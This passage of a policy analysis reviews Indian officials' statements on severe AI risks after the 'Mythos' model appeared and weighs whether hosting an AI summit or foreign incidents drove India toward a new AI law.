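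| By August | Reserve Bank | AI as an operational risk, which can include cyberattacks | Not known |
| 7 October | Shrivastava | Mythos and the attacks on Hugging Face | None reported |
| 8 October | Vaishnaw | Cybersecurity | Deepfakes, psychological disorders and other harm to users |
| 23 October | Vaishnaw | Human oversight and principles for evaluation, in general terms | Not specified |
| 6 December | MeitY | Developments in advanced models | Not specified |

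Cyberattacks are the only severe risk that comes up repeatedly in these statements. Loss of control appears indirectly, in the Hugging Face attacks and Vaishnaw's remark about oversight. None of the statements is known to mention biological or chemical weapons. The AI Governance Guidelines were clearer about loss of control in November 2025, before the summit and Mythos.

Even "cybersecurity" could mean scam emails that a chatbot writes in good Marathi, or a model that breaks into a power station without help. On 8 October Vaishnaw did not say which he meant, though he described his concern as safety "related to AI use". That phrase fits harm from everyday products better than the abilities of a new model, but he was speaking off the cuff and may not have intended the distinction.

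The two problems need different laws. India's rules on synthetic content already require platforms to remove a deepfake within three hours once a court or competent authority flags it. Removing a fake video of the finance minister, for example, prevents much of the harm. The same rule would do little about a dangerous model that anyone can download, because thousands of people might have copies before the deadline and nobody could get them back.

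A law on severe risks therefore has to apply before a model is released. It could require developers to test for certain abilities, show the results to a government body and report serious incidents. India would also have to decide what to do about foreign companies, which make the most capable models and might not offer them in India if the rules were too heavy. If the consultation paper deals mainly with takedowns, labels and children's mental health, the resulting law could help Indian users but do almost nothing about frontier risk.

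### Did the summit prepare India to react?

One explanation for the change of mind is that the summit had given India people and contacts who knew how to respond to Mythos and the later incidents. The other is that these events would have alarmed the Indian government even without the summit.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. Vaishnaw and Krishnan had spent months on the summit and on meetings with AI companies. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the summit's safety group, joined TPEC in April and by June had publicly expressed worry about AI-driven hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose systems Shrivastava cited in October, had both signed the commitments in February, and Anthropic had announced an office in Bengaluru. MeitY should therefore have known whom to contact when Mythos appeared.

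But it is not publicly known whether anyone at MeitY made that decision. Vaishnaw, Krishnan and Ravindran also had important roles in Indian AI policy before the summit. Shrivastava is even weaker evidence, because Kavita Bhatia was the mission's chief operating officer while India prepared for the summit. The job had changed hands by October, though Shrivastava may have worked on the summit in another post.

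The government used existing arrangements for its first response to Mythos, which also suggests that the summit had little influence on it. The response went through the finance ministry, and none of the bodies involved had chaired a working group. One of them, CERT-In, is part of MeitY, but it had been handling cyber incidents for about twenty years.

The summit also pushed Indian policy toward lighter regulation. During the summit, India and the United States announced an AI partnership in which both pledged rules that put growth ahead of restriction, according to The Asia Group. The pledge suggests that the summit preparations had not persuaded the government that severe risks needed stronger controls.

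The second explanation fits the order of events better. The government opposed a general AI law in December 2025 and showed no sign of changing its mind at the summit. Mythos appeared in April, and by the end of that month unnamed officials were talking about a single legal framework for AI companies. In June and July, Vaishnaw and Krishnan raised the idea in public. Shrivastava then named two foreign incidents as reasons to regulate, and MeitY blamed advanced models for the paper's delay.

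Other governments also reacted, including some that had not hosted a summit. American officials came to New Delhi to oppose global governance of AI, and four months later their government restricted exports of Anthropic's models. This did not quite contradict their position, since export controls are national, but the US government had become much more willing to intervene. According to the Business Standard column, central banks were also increasingly warning about the threat from frontier AI. The Reserve Bank would probably have done the same even if the summit had been held in another country.

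This evidence is much stronger for the warning to banks than for the proposed law. Vaishnaw did not say what had changed his mind by October, and the reason he gave in June was the age of the existing law. Deepfakes were already a political problem in India and might have led to a new law even if Anthropic had never built Mythos. The incidents abroad may have led the government to add cybersecurity to a law it was coming to want for other reasons.

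Both explanations could be partly right, with the incidents raising the alarm and the summit helping Indian officials understand it sooner. But the finance ministry warned banks within weeks of Mythos appearing, and nothing known about that warning required the summit's contacts. Even without the summit, India would very probably have warned its banks in April and would probably have been discussing a law by October.

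The summit more likely helped India's case abroad. When Shrivastava asked for a place in the talks between Washington and Beijing, he described India as one of the leaders of the Global South, a claim that is easier to make after hosting delegations from more than a hundred countries. Modi had already argued for poorer countries' interests in Paris a year before the summit, so the summit strengthened an existing claim.

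The summit will deserve more of the credit if, in the consultation paper, MeitY proposes to use tests from the Trusted AI Commons or attributes the sections on severe risk to members of the summit's safety group.
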